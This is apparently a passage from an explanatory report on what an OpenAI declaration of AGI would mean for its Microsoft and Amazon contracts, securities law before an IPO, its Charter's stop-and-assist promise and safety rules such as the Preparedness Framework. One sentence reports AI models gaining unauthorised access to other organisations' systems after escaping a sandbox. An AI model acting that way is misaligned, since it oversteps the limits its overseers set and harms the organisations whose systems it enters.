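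If OpenAI met its long-term targets, the old terms could have cost it up to $135 billion through 2030. At a 20% share, that implies total revenue of about $675 billion. OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after the first $190 billion of revenue, which The Information's source expected to happen sometime in 2028 if OpenAI met those targets.

### What each side gained

OpenAI gained the most obvious benefit, a possible saving of $97 billion. It had been seeking a reduction for some time. Before the October agreement, The Information reported that OpenAI had told some shareholders it expected the share going to commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, to fall from just under 20% of revenue to about 8% by the end of the decade. That would have saved it more than $50 billion. The percentage stayed the same, and the possible saving comes from the cap instead.

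Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) also reports that the cap could help OpenAI strengthen its long-term case to investors as it prepares to sell shares to the public. Investors can account for a maximum of $38 billion much more easily than for a fifth of revenue owed until an unnamed panel decides that a system meets an unpublished definition of AGI.

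OpenAI can also sell all its products through any cloud company, although they usually still launch first on Azure. Foley thinks Microsoft mainly gave formal approval to what was already happening, since OpenAI had arrangements with both Google and Amazon. Even so, having permission means OpenAI doesn't have to worry about being sued.

The April terms gave OpenAI, without any proof of AGI, much of what a verified AGI would have given it under the October terms. Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's API is no longer exclusive to Azure. The main exception is the payments, which continue but are now capped.

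Microsoft also gained from the new terms, though less obviously. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, which The Decoder puts at 20%. The revenue share it still receives from OpenAI no longer depends on a decision about AGI. If OpenAI meets its targets and reaches the cap in 2028, Microsoft will have received about as much as it would have under the old terms if the panel had verified AGI then.

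The invented example shows when that is a good bargain. Microsoft gives up a chance of $30 billion in exchange for a certain $18 billion. If those are the only two outcomes, and *p* is the probability that the panel verifies AGI on 1 January 2028, the old terms are worth

(1 − *p*) × $30 billion

on average. That equals $18 billion when *p* is 40%. On the payments alone, Microsoft should prefer the new terms only if it thinks verification is more likely than that, or if it is willing to pay for certainty. Nobody outside the company knows what probability it had in mind.

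Microsoft also recovers part of what it gave up, because it owns a large part of OpenAI. Its stake was about 27% in October 2025, though new investors may have reduced it since then. At 27%, $97 billion in savings for OpenAI would make Microsoft's stake worth roughly $26 billion more, ignoring tax and the delay before the savings arrive.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $280 billion. With that much on order, OpenAI is more useful to Microsoft if it can raise money and sell its products widely. Analysts at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, saw other advantages. Wes Miller thought the looser terms might distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking customers in, and David Berry pointed out that Microsoft could now choose the best models from several companies,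 including Anthropic.

### Could OpenAI still cut Microsoft off?

Nothing in the terms published since April 2026 supports the claim, which commentators still sometimes make, that OpenAI could end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. The claim had a sound basis when Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* described the AGI clause as a source of tension in the companies' negotiations, but it was already largely wrong by the end of October 2025, when Microsoft secured rights to post-AGI models.

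If OpenAI declared an internal AGI this month, Microsoft would keep its licence, its capped revenue share and its stake in the company.

If the licence excludes internal models, OpenAI might still be able to keep a system from Microsoft by never turning it into a product. But it could do that with any model, whether or not it called the model AGI.

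## Whether a declaration would still move money

No publicly known payment now depends on OpenAI declaring AGI. The Microsoft revenue share no longer does, and Amazon has already paid in full for an investment that reportedly had an AGI condition. A declaration could still affect money indirectly by changing what investors and customers think OpenAI is worth. But the company is preparing to sell shares to the public, and US securities law makes claiming AGI much riskier in a share offering than at a press briefing.

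### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon and OpenAI announced the investment on 27 February 2026. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Two days earlier, while the terms were still under negotiation, The Information had reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives. The Financial Times also identified the milestone as AGI, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

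The official documents neither confirm nor rule this out. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed companies file after major events, lists two triggers that would require Amazon to buy the remaining shares: a US stock-market listing and "specified milestones". The contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the second trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event". If OpenAI gave notice of one, Amazon would have five business days to buy the remaining shares. Amazon blacked out the definition, and nothing in the readable text mentions AGI or says who would decide that the event had happened.

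A note at the top of the contract describes the redacted information as "not material". That judgment concerns Amazon's shareholders, for whom $35 billion is just over 1% of the company's value of about $2.8 trillion. The redacted definition could still matter a great deal to OpenAI's shareholders.

Amazon could also choose to buy the shares early. It told regulators on 31 July that it had invested the full $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. After the first $15 billion, it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June, without explaining why.

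Amazon's purchases do not show that OpenAI had met an AGI milestone. A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, except any it could not yet legally buy. Amazon bought them in at least two parts, so the $13.7 billion looks like a voluntary purchase. The last $21.3 billion could in principle have been compulsory, but a few weeks later Altman was still describing AGI as something OpenAI would reach by December. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026) cites the Financial Times for the finding that neither condition had been met, but the article is an AI-generated summary and therefore only weak support.

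The listing condition hadn't been met either. OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing by then, but the contract didn't require Amazon to pay until at least five business days after a public filing.

Amazon had other reasons to pay early. 金融界 also attributes to the Financial Times the claim that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April, which let Amazon's cloud business sell more of OpenAI's products. This is plausible because Amazon would have lost its right to buy the shares if its separate collaboration agreement with OpenAI had ended, perhaps because of a dispute with Microsoft. Waiting would have left Amazon exposed to that risk without changing the price, which the contract fixed at about $688 a share. OpenAI had also agreed to buy another $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years, so Amazon had an interest in keeping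 OpenAI well funded.

Even if Amazon had waited, an AGI declaration might have been worth much less than $35 billion to OpenAI. If the milestone was AGI, and a listing would have forced Amazon to pay six months after a declaration this month, the declaration would only have brought the payment forward. At an interest rate of 8% a year, having $35 billion six months early is worth about $1.4 billion. The declaration would have been worth the full $35 billion only if OpenAI had failed to list before the commitment expired at the end of 2028 and Amazon had also chosen not to buy.

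### Does any other contract depend on AGI?

SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to invest $30 billion in the same funding round. *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, Sharma's summary of a report by The Information, says they were to pay in three instalments over the year. The Information reported an AGI condition on Amazon's investment but apparently not on theirs. This is some evidence that SoftBank and Nvidia had no such condition, since the same reporters were covering the same round, but the full contracts are not public.

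On the day of the announcement, Altman appeared on CNBC with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause like Microsoft's. His remark and The Information's report could both be true, because Amazon's reported condition would have triggered a payment rather than ended the deal. The remark also doesn't cover older contracts, or new ones in which AGI changes a price without ending the deal.

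OpenAI is a private company, so it doesn't have to publish its contracts. The Amazon letter became public because Amazon is listed, but it refers to several other agreements that haven't been published, including the collaboration agreement and the terms for cloud services. Loan agreements, data-centre leases and executives' pay contracts could also contain AGI conditions. There is no particular reason to think they do, but outsiders can't check.

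This would be easier to check if OpenAI went public. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must publish a registration statement and file its material contracts with it. OpenAI could still redact some terms, as Amazon did, but a term that could move billions of dollars would be much harder to call immaterial in OpenAI's own filing than in Amazon's.

### The planned listing

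OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially in June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review a draft before investors see it.

OpenAI had been expected to list in 2026. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune's editor that an IPO would be "ill-timed" given concerns about AI safety and wouldn't happen until 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

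Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise money privately. According to EconoTimes, which names no source, the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than OpenAI had hoped, so it cut its targets to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and it still hasn't completed the round.

OpenAI therefore has a motive to sound impressive in the next few months. It also has more reason than usual to be careful, because investors who lose money on its shares may later scrutinize its executives' claims.

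### How the law treats optimism, opinion and fact

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements about *material* facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague optimism, or "puffery", on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, so it already covers OpenAI's fundraising.

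Opinions fall in between. In a 2015 case about Omnicare, a supplier of drugs to nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company that says it believes it has built AGI, without having compared the system with human workers, might be in a similar position.

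The table applies these distinctions to things OpenAI has said or might say. The last two are hypothetical.

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Puffery |
| The president personally thinks the company has reached AGI | An opinion, misleading mainly if he doesn't believe it or is hiding facts that undercut it |
| The company will have an internal system its chief executive would call AGI by December | A forecast, and a vague one |
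| The board has found that a system meets the Charter definition | Partly a fact (the board met and decided) and partly an opinion that implies a serious inquiry |
| Judges preferred the system's work to professionals' on 240 of 400 randomly chosen tasks | A specific fact that documents could prove false |

It is hard to say whether "AGI" by itself makes a specific claim. An investor who sued could argue that it does, because the Charter defines AGI in terms of performance at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could reply that the definition has many reasonable readings and that Altman has publicly called AGI poorly defined and an irrelevant marketing term. That would be a decent defence of a remark at a launch event. But Altman's comments would be embarrassing if OpenAI later put AGI at the centre of its case to investors, because they would suggest that its chief executive didn't take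 the claim seriously.

### Why a prospectus is riskier than a press briefing

The standard of fault is the biggest difference. To win under Rule 10b-5, an investor must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was at least reckless. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements, an investor generally doesn't have to prove either. If the document contains a material falsehood, the company is liable even if everyone involved believed it. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they show they investigated properly. The Omnicare ruling protects a sincere opinion in a registration statement, but only if the company doesn't leave out what investors need to know about the basis for that opinion.

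If OpenAI sold 500 million new shares at $100 each and they were worth $70 when investors sued over a false claim of AGI, damages could reach $30 a share, or $15 billion. OpenAI could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused some or all of the fall, but it would bear the burden of proof.

Forecasts also get less protection in an IPO. A 1995 law shields many predictions by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings. OpenAI could still argue that its warnings made a forecast harmless, a defence courts recognised before the law existed, but its position would be weaker than Amazon's or Microsoft's if they made the same statement.

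A prospectus would probably also have to explain what OpenAI meant by AGI. That would help investors but weaken the company's best defence, because a defined claim is easier to disprove. If OpenAI defined AGI by results on a list of office tasks, for example, anyone could ask for the results. The company's lawyers will very likely prefer to describe what its models can do and leave the term out, or use it only in the mission statement.

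Section 11 also covers material facts that a company was required to include but left out. If OpenAI had an internal system that was about to transform its business, or one that it had decided was too dangerous to sell, it could keep quiet about that system at a press briefing. But it might have to describe the effect on its business or the risk in a prospectus, whether or not it called the system AGI.

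Once a company has started going public, even remarks to journalists can cause trouble, because the SEC restricts publicity that could stir up demand for shares before investors have a prospectus. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google then added the text to its registration statement. Brockman's briefing in September came about three months after OpenAI's confidential filing. His remark probably did no harm, because product news aimed at customers is usually safe and a listing was still months away, but the same remark would be riskier in the week before a share sale.

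### Enforcement against overstated AI claims

Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle with the SEC. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to help pick investments, but it didn't have that ability.

In later cases, companies credited machines with work that people secretly did. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by claiming that a drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers. Most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. That April, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases.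 Prosecutors said contractors did almost all of them by hand. Nate was a private company, but that did not protect him from prosecution.

The closest parallel to an AGI claim is a consumer protection case. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission case. One of the agency's complaints was that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The Charter definition also compares AI with humans, but across most of the economy, and OpenAI hasn't published a test on that scale either.

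All of these cases involved facts that an investigator could check, such as who was taking the orders, rather than whether a real and very capable model deserved an impressive label. A regulator would therefore probably not pursue a bare claim of AGI, but would examine the specific figures around it. If OpenAI told investors that a system worked without supervision while its staff were quietly correcting a third of the output, it would have much the same problem as Presto.

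### What happened after the "AGI era" remark

Brockman's remark in September 2026 looks like a natural experiment. If the word moves money, investors and customers should have reacted.

The evidence on investors is mixed. OpenAI's September target of $1.4 trillion was about 64% above the $852 billion valuation of its previous round, which suggests that the company expected a good deal of enthusiasm. It didn't get as much as it wanted, but the reduced target of $1.25 trillion is still 47% above the earlier valuation. EconoTimes doesn't give the exact date in September, so OpenAI may have set the original target before Brockman spoke. Toby Walsh had suggested that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and the shortfall is mild evidence that calling its technology AGI isn't enough.

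There is less evidence about customers. ChatGPT was approaching one billion weekly users at the end of July, according to PYMNTS, but no public figures separate people who signed up because of the word "AGI" from those who wanted a better model. OpenAI had also cut the price of two models on 30 July, which would have brought in some business anyway.

Rivals do not seem to have responded by declaring AGI themselves. Altman told Shontell he was working on a pact with other AI companies to slow down while safety research caught up. That was more likely a response to fears about safety than to Brockman, because an Anthropic researcher had caused widespread alarm that week by warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's fundraising went well without help from OpenAI's announcement. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that the newly listed company had sold another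 147 million shares, which usually happens when demand for an IPO is strong.

None of this can isolate the effect of the word. Brockman made the remark while launching Astra, and Fried reported both in the same headline. Anyone who bought or invested the next day could have been responding to the claim, the model's test scores or the model itself. OpenAI has no public share price that might have jumped when he spoke. By the time investors decided about the private round, they had also seen other news, including the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the dismissal of three safety researchers. The word could have helped OpenAI while everything else hurt it, or it could have had no effect.

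Siegler joked that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using AGI in its marketing. That may be true for a product launch, but it is less clear for a company about to publish a prospectus.

A better experiment would show two groups of investors the same description of a model and tell only one group that its maker considers it AGI. Declaring an internal system AGI would also come closer to isolating the effect of the word, because no product would go on sale that day. But investors couldn't try the system, so they would have to treat the declaration as evidence of what it could do. The effect of the word would again be hard to separate from the effect of the model.

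## What OpenAI's Charter and nonprofit mission would require

Almost none of OpenAI's many promises about AGI depend on the company declaring that it has built AGI. The most specific promise in its Charter applies when someone else is about to build it first. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, has legal force, but it would apply in the same way before and after a declaration. Under an earlier arrangement, the nonprofit would have governed the technology once OpenAI reached AGI, but the October 2025 restructuring ended it.

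### The stop-and-assist commitment

The OpenAI Charter warns that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI "before we do". The Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

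The promise makes sense only if OpenAI cares more about how AGI turns out than about who builds it. Under the Charter, OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. Brockman has said, "The true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity," which critics of the restructuring quoted in an open letter (Not For Private Gain, 2025).

A project has to meet four conditions. It must be value-aligned, though the Charter doesn't specify whose values count. The natural reading is that the project must share OpenAI's aim of benefiting everyone, which would rule out one intended to reserve AGI for a single government. It must also be safety-conscious, which describes how its people work rather than whether they have succeeded. If OpenAI demanded proof that a rival's AGI would be safe, no project could qualify, because nobody can prove this about a system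 that doesn't exist yet.

The project must also be close to AGI, and whether any project is close depends on how one reads the Charter's definition. Nobody is close on the strictest reading, but OpenAI and Anthropic may both have built AGI already on the loosest.

Finally, the project must come close to building AGI "before we do", which is ambiguous. It could mean before OpenAI comes close, so that OpenAI owes help only to a rival with a clear lead. Or it could mean before OpenAI builds AGI, so that OpenAI owes help even to a rival that is level with it. OpenAI's stated reason for the promise supports the second reading, because a race leaves the least time for safety when the competitors are level, though most people would probably assume the first.

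A project needs only about a 29% chance of success each year to meet the suggested trigger, assuming that chance stays constant, because its chance of failing two years in a row is then 0.71 × 0.71, or roughly half. It also doesn't have to be the favourite. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70% chance. The rival meets the trigger, but OpenAI would still build AGI first about 57% of the time if their chances are independent and constant over time.

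OpenAI's own declaration wouldn't trigger its promise to help a rival. If the declaration were correct, it would more or less end the promise, because no rival could then come close to building AGI before OpenAI did. This gives the company a small motive to declare early if a rival looks likely to qualify. But the commitment would end only if OpenAI actually had AGI. If the declaration relied on a convenient reading of the definition, others could argue that OpenAI still owed its help under a stricter one.

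### Does Anthropic qualify?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety, and it is also a public benefit corporation.

The best evidence that Anthropic is close to AGI is what OpenAI's leaders believe about their own company. Altman forecast that OpenAI would have an internal AGI by the end of 2026, and Brockman thinks it has already reached AGI. Anthropic's public models are about as capable as OpenAI's, and each company leads on some benchmarks. Anyone who agrees with Altman or Brockman should therefore give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2028, unless OpenAI has a large hidden lead.

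OpenAI may have some lead. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, produced by an unreleased model stronger than Astra. But Anthropic has unreleased models too, and two years is long compared with the few months that usually separate the companies' releases.

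It is harder to argue that Anthropic has come close to AGI *before* OpenAI. Its higher revenue doesn't measure ability, and neither company has consistently led on tests. If the promise requires a clear lead, the public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has one.

Anthropic can cite its decision not to sell Mythos Preview generally as evidence of its concern for safety, but some of its own researchers have expressed doubts. Jacob Coxon, whose warning caused alarm in September, left the company and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly supported Coxon. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Not For Private Gain adds that Anthropic's models, like Meta's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone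 accidentally left the models outside a sandbox.

Hubinger's admission doesn't disqualify Anthropic as a safety-conscious project, because people who try their best and admit what they haven't solved are safety-conscious in the ordinary sense. Coxon's objection is stronger because it concerns conduct. He accuses both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself. But if Anthropic is racing partly because OpenAI is, OpenAI could remove some of the pressure by stopping, which is what the Charter was meant to achieve.

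OpenAI could set a stricter test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Curi and colleagues report. If OpenAI used that standard, every project would fail, including its own, and the promise would have no effect when the danger it describes was greatest.

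A better objection is that if the two leading companies became one project, whoever ran it would have more power than either has now. The Charter itself commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". This is a serious drawback, but it counts against the promise to help any leading company, not just Anthropic. OpenAI could have seen in 2018 that helping the leader would leave it with fewer rivals.

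Based on estimates by OpenAI's leaders, Anthropic probably meets the suggested trigger, and it is safety-conscious in the ordinary sense. But it does not have a clear lead, which is a reasonable ground for OpenAI to keep competing for now. OpenAI has not publicly relied on that ground, or on any other reading of the promise.

Keeping the promise would also be difficult in practice. Anthropic would have to want OpenAI's help. OpenAI has committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of cloud services and would still owe that money if it stopped competing, although the spare computing power might be the most useful thing it could offer. An agreement between two leading companies that one will stop competing could also violate antitrust law.

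### Slowing down together

In September the leading companies began to discuss a different response to the same worry. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) described one version, a pact between rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours.

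Under a shared slowdown, every company stays in business and none has to judge whether a rival deserves its help. A slowdown also suits a close race better, because nobody has to work out who is ahead. But it fails if one important developer refuses to join. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this objection that same week: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His argument is weaker against the Charter's promise, under which the leading project would continue at full speed with OpenAI's support.

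### "Our principles" and the Charter

Altman published "Our principles" on 26 April 2026, the day before Microsoft and OpenAI announced the terms that ended the AGI clause. Its five principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains no stop-and-assist commitment and doesn't mention the Charter.

In the closest passage, under resilience, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This covers one case that the Charter's promise doesn't, since OpenAI might have to pause and collaborate even while it was ahead. The passage is otherwise much weaker. It describes what OpenAI expects rather than what it will do, it suggests no trigger, and OpenAI could collaborate on safety while still competing for customers.

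The Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the commitment to step aside in it, and leaving that commitment out of the newer document doesn't withdraw it. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far when it compared the two documents under a heading that announced OpenAI would no longer step aside. When Not For Private Gain checked in September, it found that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it now regarded the obligation.

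OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether the Charter or Altman's "Our principles" governs if they conflict. Their stated roles are similar. The Charter sets out the principles OpenAI uses to carry out its mission, and "Our principles" lists "the principles that guide our work". The Charter has the better claim to govern, because OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general refer to it by name. Altman also promised in "Our principles" that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. If the company had dropped the commitment without telling anyone, it would have broken that promise in the same document. The more charitable view is that the commitment stands and OpenAI prefers not to discuss it.

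### Where the mission has legal force

A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation states its purpose, which its directors have a legal duty to pursue. The OpenAI nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". The certificate matters more than the widely discussed mission summaries on the nonprofit's tax forms. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed those summaries six times across nine filings and had removed every reference to safety from the latest one. That change may reflect the company's priorities, or only its drafting, but it didn't amend the certificate.

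The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its 2025 restructuring. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the business to have the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, the business's directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The business must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published its first report by September.

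California and Delaware treat the Charter slightly differently. California requires the business to publish it, and describes it as the principles the business will use. The commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include the business using those principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

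The same statement argues that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the business's own certificate of incorporation to bind it legally, and it isn't there. That is probably right, in that no court would order OpenAI to start helping Anthropic. But the commitment may still have some indirect force. It appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety", and OpenAI gave a safety reason for it, so there is a good argument that deciding whether to honour it is a safety issue. In that case, the directors would have to ignore the effect on shareholders. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

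OpenAI might also be able to change the Charter. The California memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text posted there in October 2025 or whatever OpenAI posts there later. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the business's mission, but no such rule covers the Charter. The first reading is more sensible, because a concession that OpenAI could edit at will would have meant very little.

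### Does reaching AGI trigger any duty?

Only the Charter clearly defines AGI. The California memorandum and Delaware's announcement both use the term several times without explaining it. Because both refer to the Charter, a court that needed a definition would very likely start with the Charter's and have to interpret its ambiguous wording.

None of the published commitments takes effect when OpenAI reaches AGI. California's drafters seem to have made sure that little depends on the term. For example, OpenAI must reduce the risks of "AI and of AGI", so it can't avoid this duty by arguing that a dangerous model falls short of AGI.

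Before the restructuring, Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft had no licence to AGI at the time, so if the board had found that a system qualified, the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it, offered people subsidised access or handed control to a public body. The nonprofit no longer has any special right to govern AGI. It appoints the business's directors and has a say over safety and security, but those powers apply equally to a chatbot and an AGI. Not For Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss", while accepting that the old right would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

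The Charter would still require OpenAI to use any influence it has over an internal AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. In his newer principles, Altman aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", though he allows that OpenAI may sometimes have to give people less freedom for the sake of resilience. Under both documents, OpenAI could keep a dangerous system inside the company, but it would find it very hard to justify keeping a safe one inside for years because using it earned more than selling it. Neither document sets a deadline, and OpenAI would have the same duty even if it never used the term AGI.

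### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, came closest to making a court decide whether a system was AGI. In February 2024 he sued the company in a California state court and asked the judge to rule, among other things, that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence.

The case would have been hard to win because GPT-4 could write competently about almost anything but couldn't do most jobs by itself. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before any court had ruled on the question. In August he filed a new one in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit.

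Musk's federal case reached a jury in 2026. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not rule on his allegations, according to The Decoder (2026).

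OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether it had betrayed its mission, what AGI means or whether the Charter binds anyone. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The judge suggested that Musk's appeal would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). Even if he won, the appeals court would most likely send the case back for another trial rather than interpret the mission itself.

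Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of the business "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, later testified at the trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, which is some evidence against Weissman's view. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

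### Who could enforce the promises

| Commitment | Where it appears | Who could enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-assist | The Charter | Nobody directly; an attorney general could argue that OpenAI was ignoring the Charter's principles |
| The nonprofit's mission | Its certificate of incorporation | Either attorney general, by suing over the directors' duties |
| The business's mission | Its own certificate and the 2025 undertakings | The nonprofit, by replacing directors; shareholders with at least 2%, by suing |
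| Putting the mission first on safety | The same | The same, and either attorney general |
| Annual public reports | The 2025 undertakings | Either attorney general; California through a San Francisco court |

The public can't enforce any of these directly. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's as "all of humanity". Anthropic would also have trouble suing to make OpenAI help it, because it has no contract with OpenAI and gave nothing in return for the promise.

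The nonprofit could act faster than a court, but it has a lot to lose. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake in the business at close to $200 billion, much of which would disappear if OpenAI stopped competing. In September, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the business's board.

If Anthropic announced next month that it was six months from AGI and a full year ahead, and OpenAI refused even to discuss helping, Delaware's attorney general could demand to know how OpenAI's directors had reached that decision. She would have a strong case that they had broken the rule about considering only the mission if their emails showed that they were protecting the share price. But a court would probably leave the decision to them if the emails showed that they had honestly concluded that two competing companies were safer than one.

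## Which safety rules and laws an internal AGI would trigger

No law in force appears to impose a duty on OpenAI just for building AGI. An internal AGI would still trigger several rules, because OpenAI's safety policy applies based on what a model can do, and the main laws apply largely based on how much computing power was used to train it. OpenAI would have to test and monitor the system, and send a confidential summary of its risks to a California state agency. Nobody outside the company would have to approve the system before staff used it.

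The table covers one test case, in which OpenAI has a system that meets the Charter definition of AGI and its staff use it for daily work, but the company doesn't release it.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | Does internal use count? | Whom OpenAI must tell | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Dangerous abilities in three categories | Yes | Nobody outside the company | OpenAI's leadership and board |
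| California's SB 53 | Computing power used in training, plus revenue | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody, under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Yes | A new state office | Nobody, under this law |
| US pre-release review | OpenAI's decision to take part | Only if OpenAI volunteers the system | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Computing power or ability, normally once a model is on the market | Probably not | The EU's AI Office, if the Act applies | The European Commission, if the Act applies |

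### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI sets measurable thresholds for each category and promises not to deploy a very capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

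Each category has two levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, so this level can restrict a system that OpenAI never releases. The framework also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

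AI self-improvement is the category closest to what people fear from an internal AGI. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent better than human research scientists, or several months in which OpenAI made progress five times as fast as in 2024.

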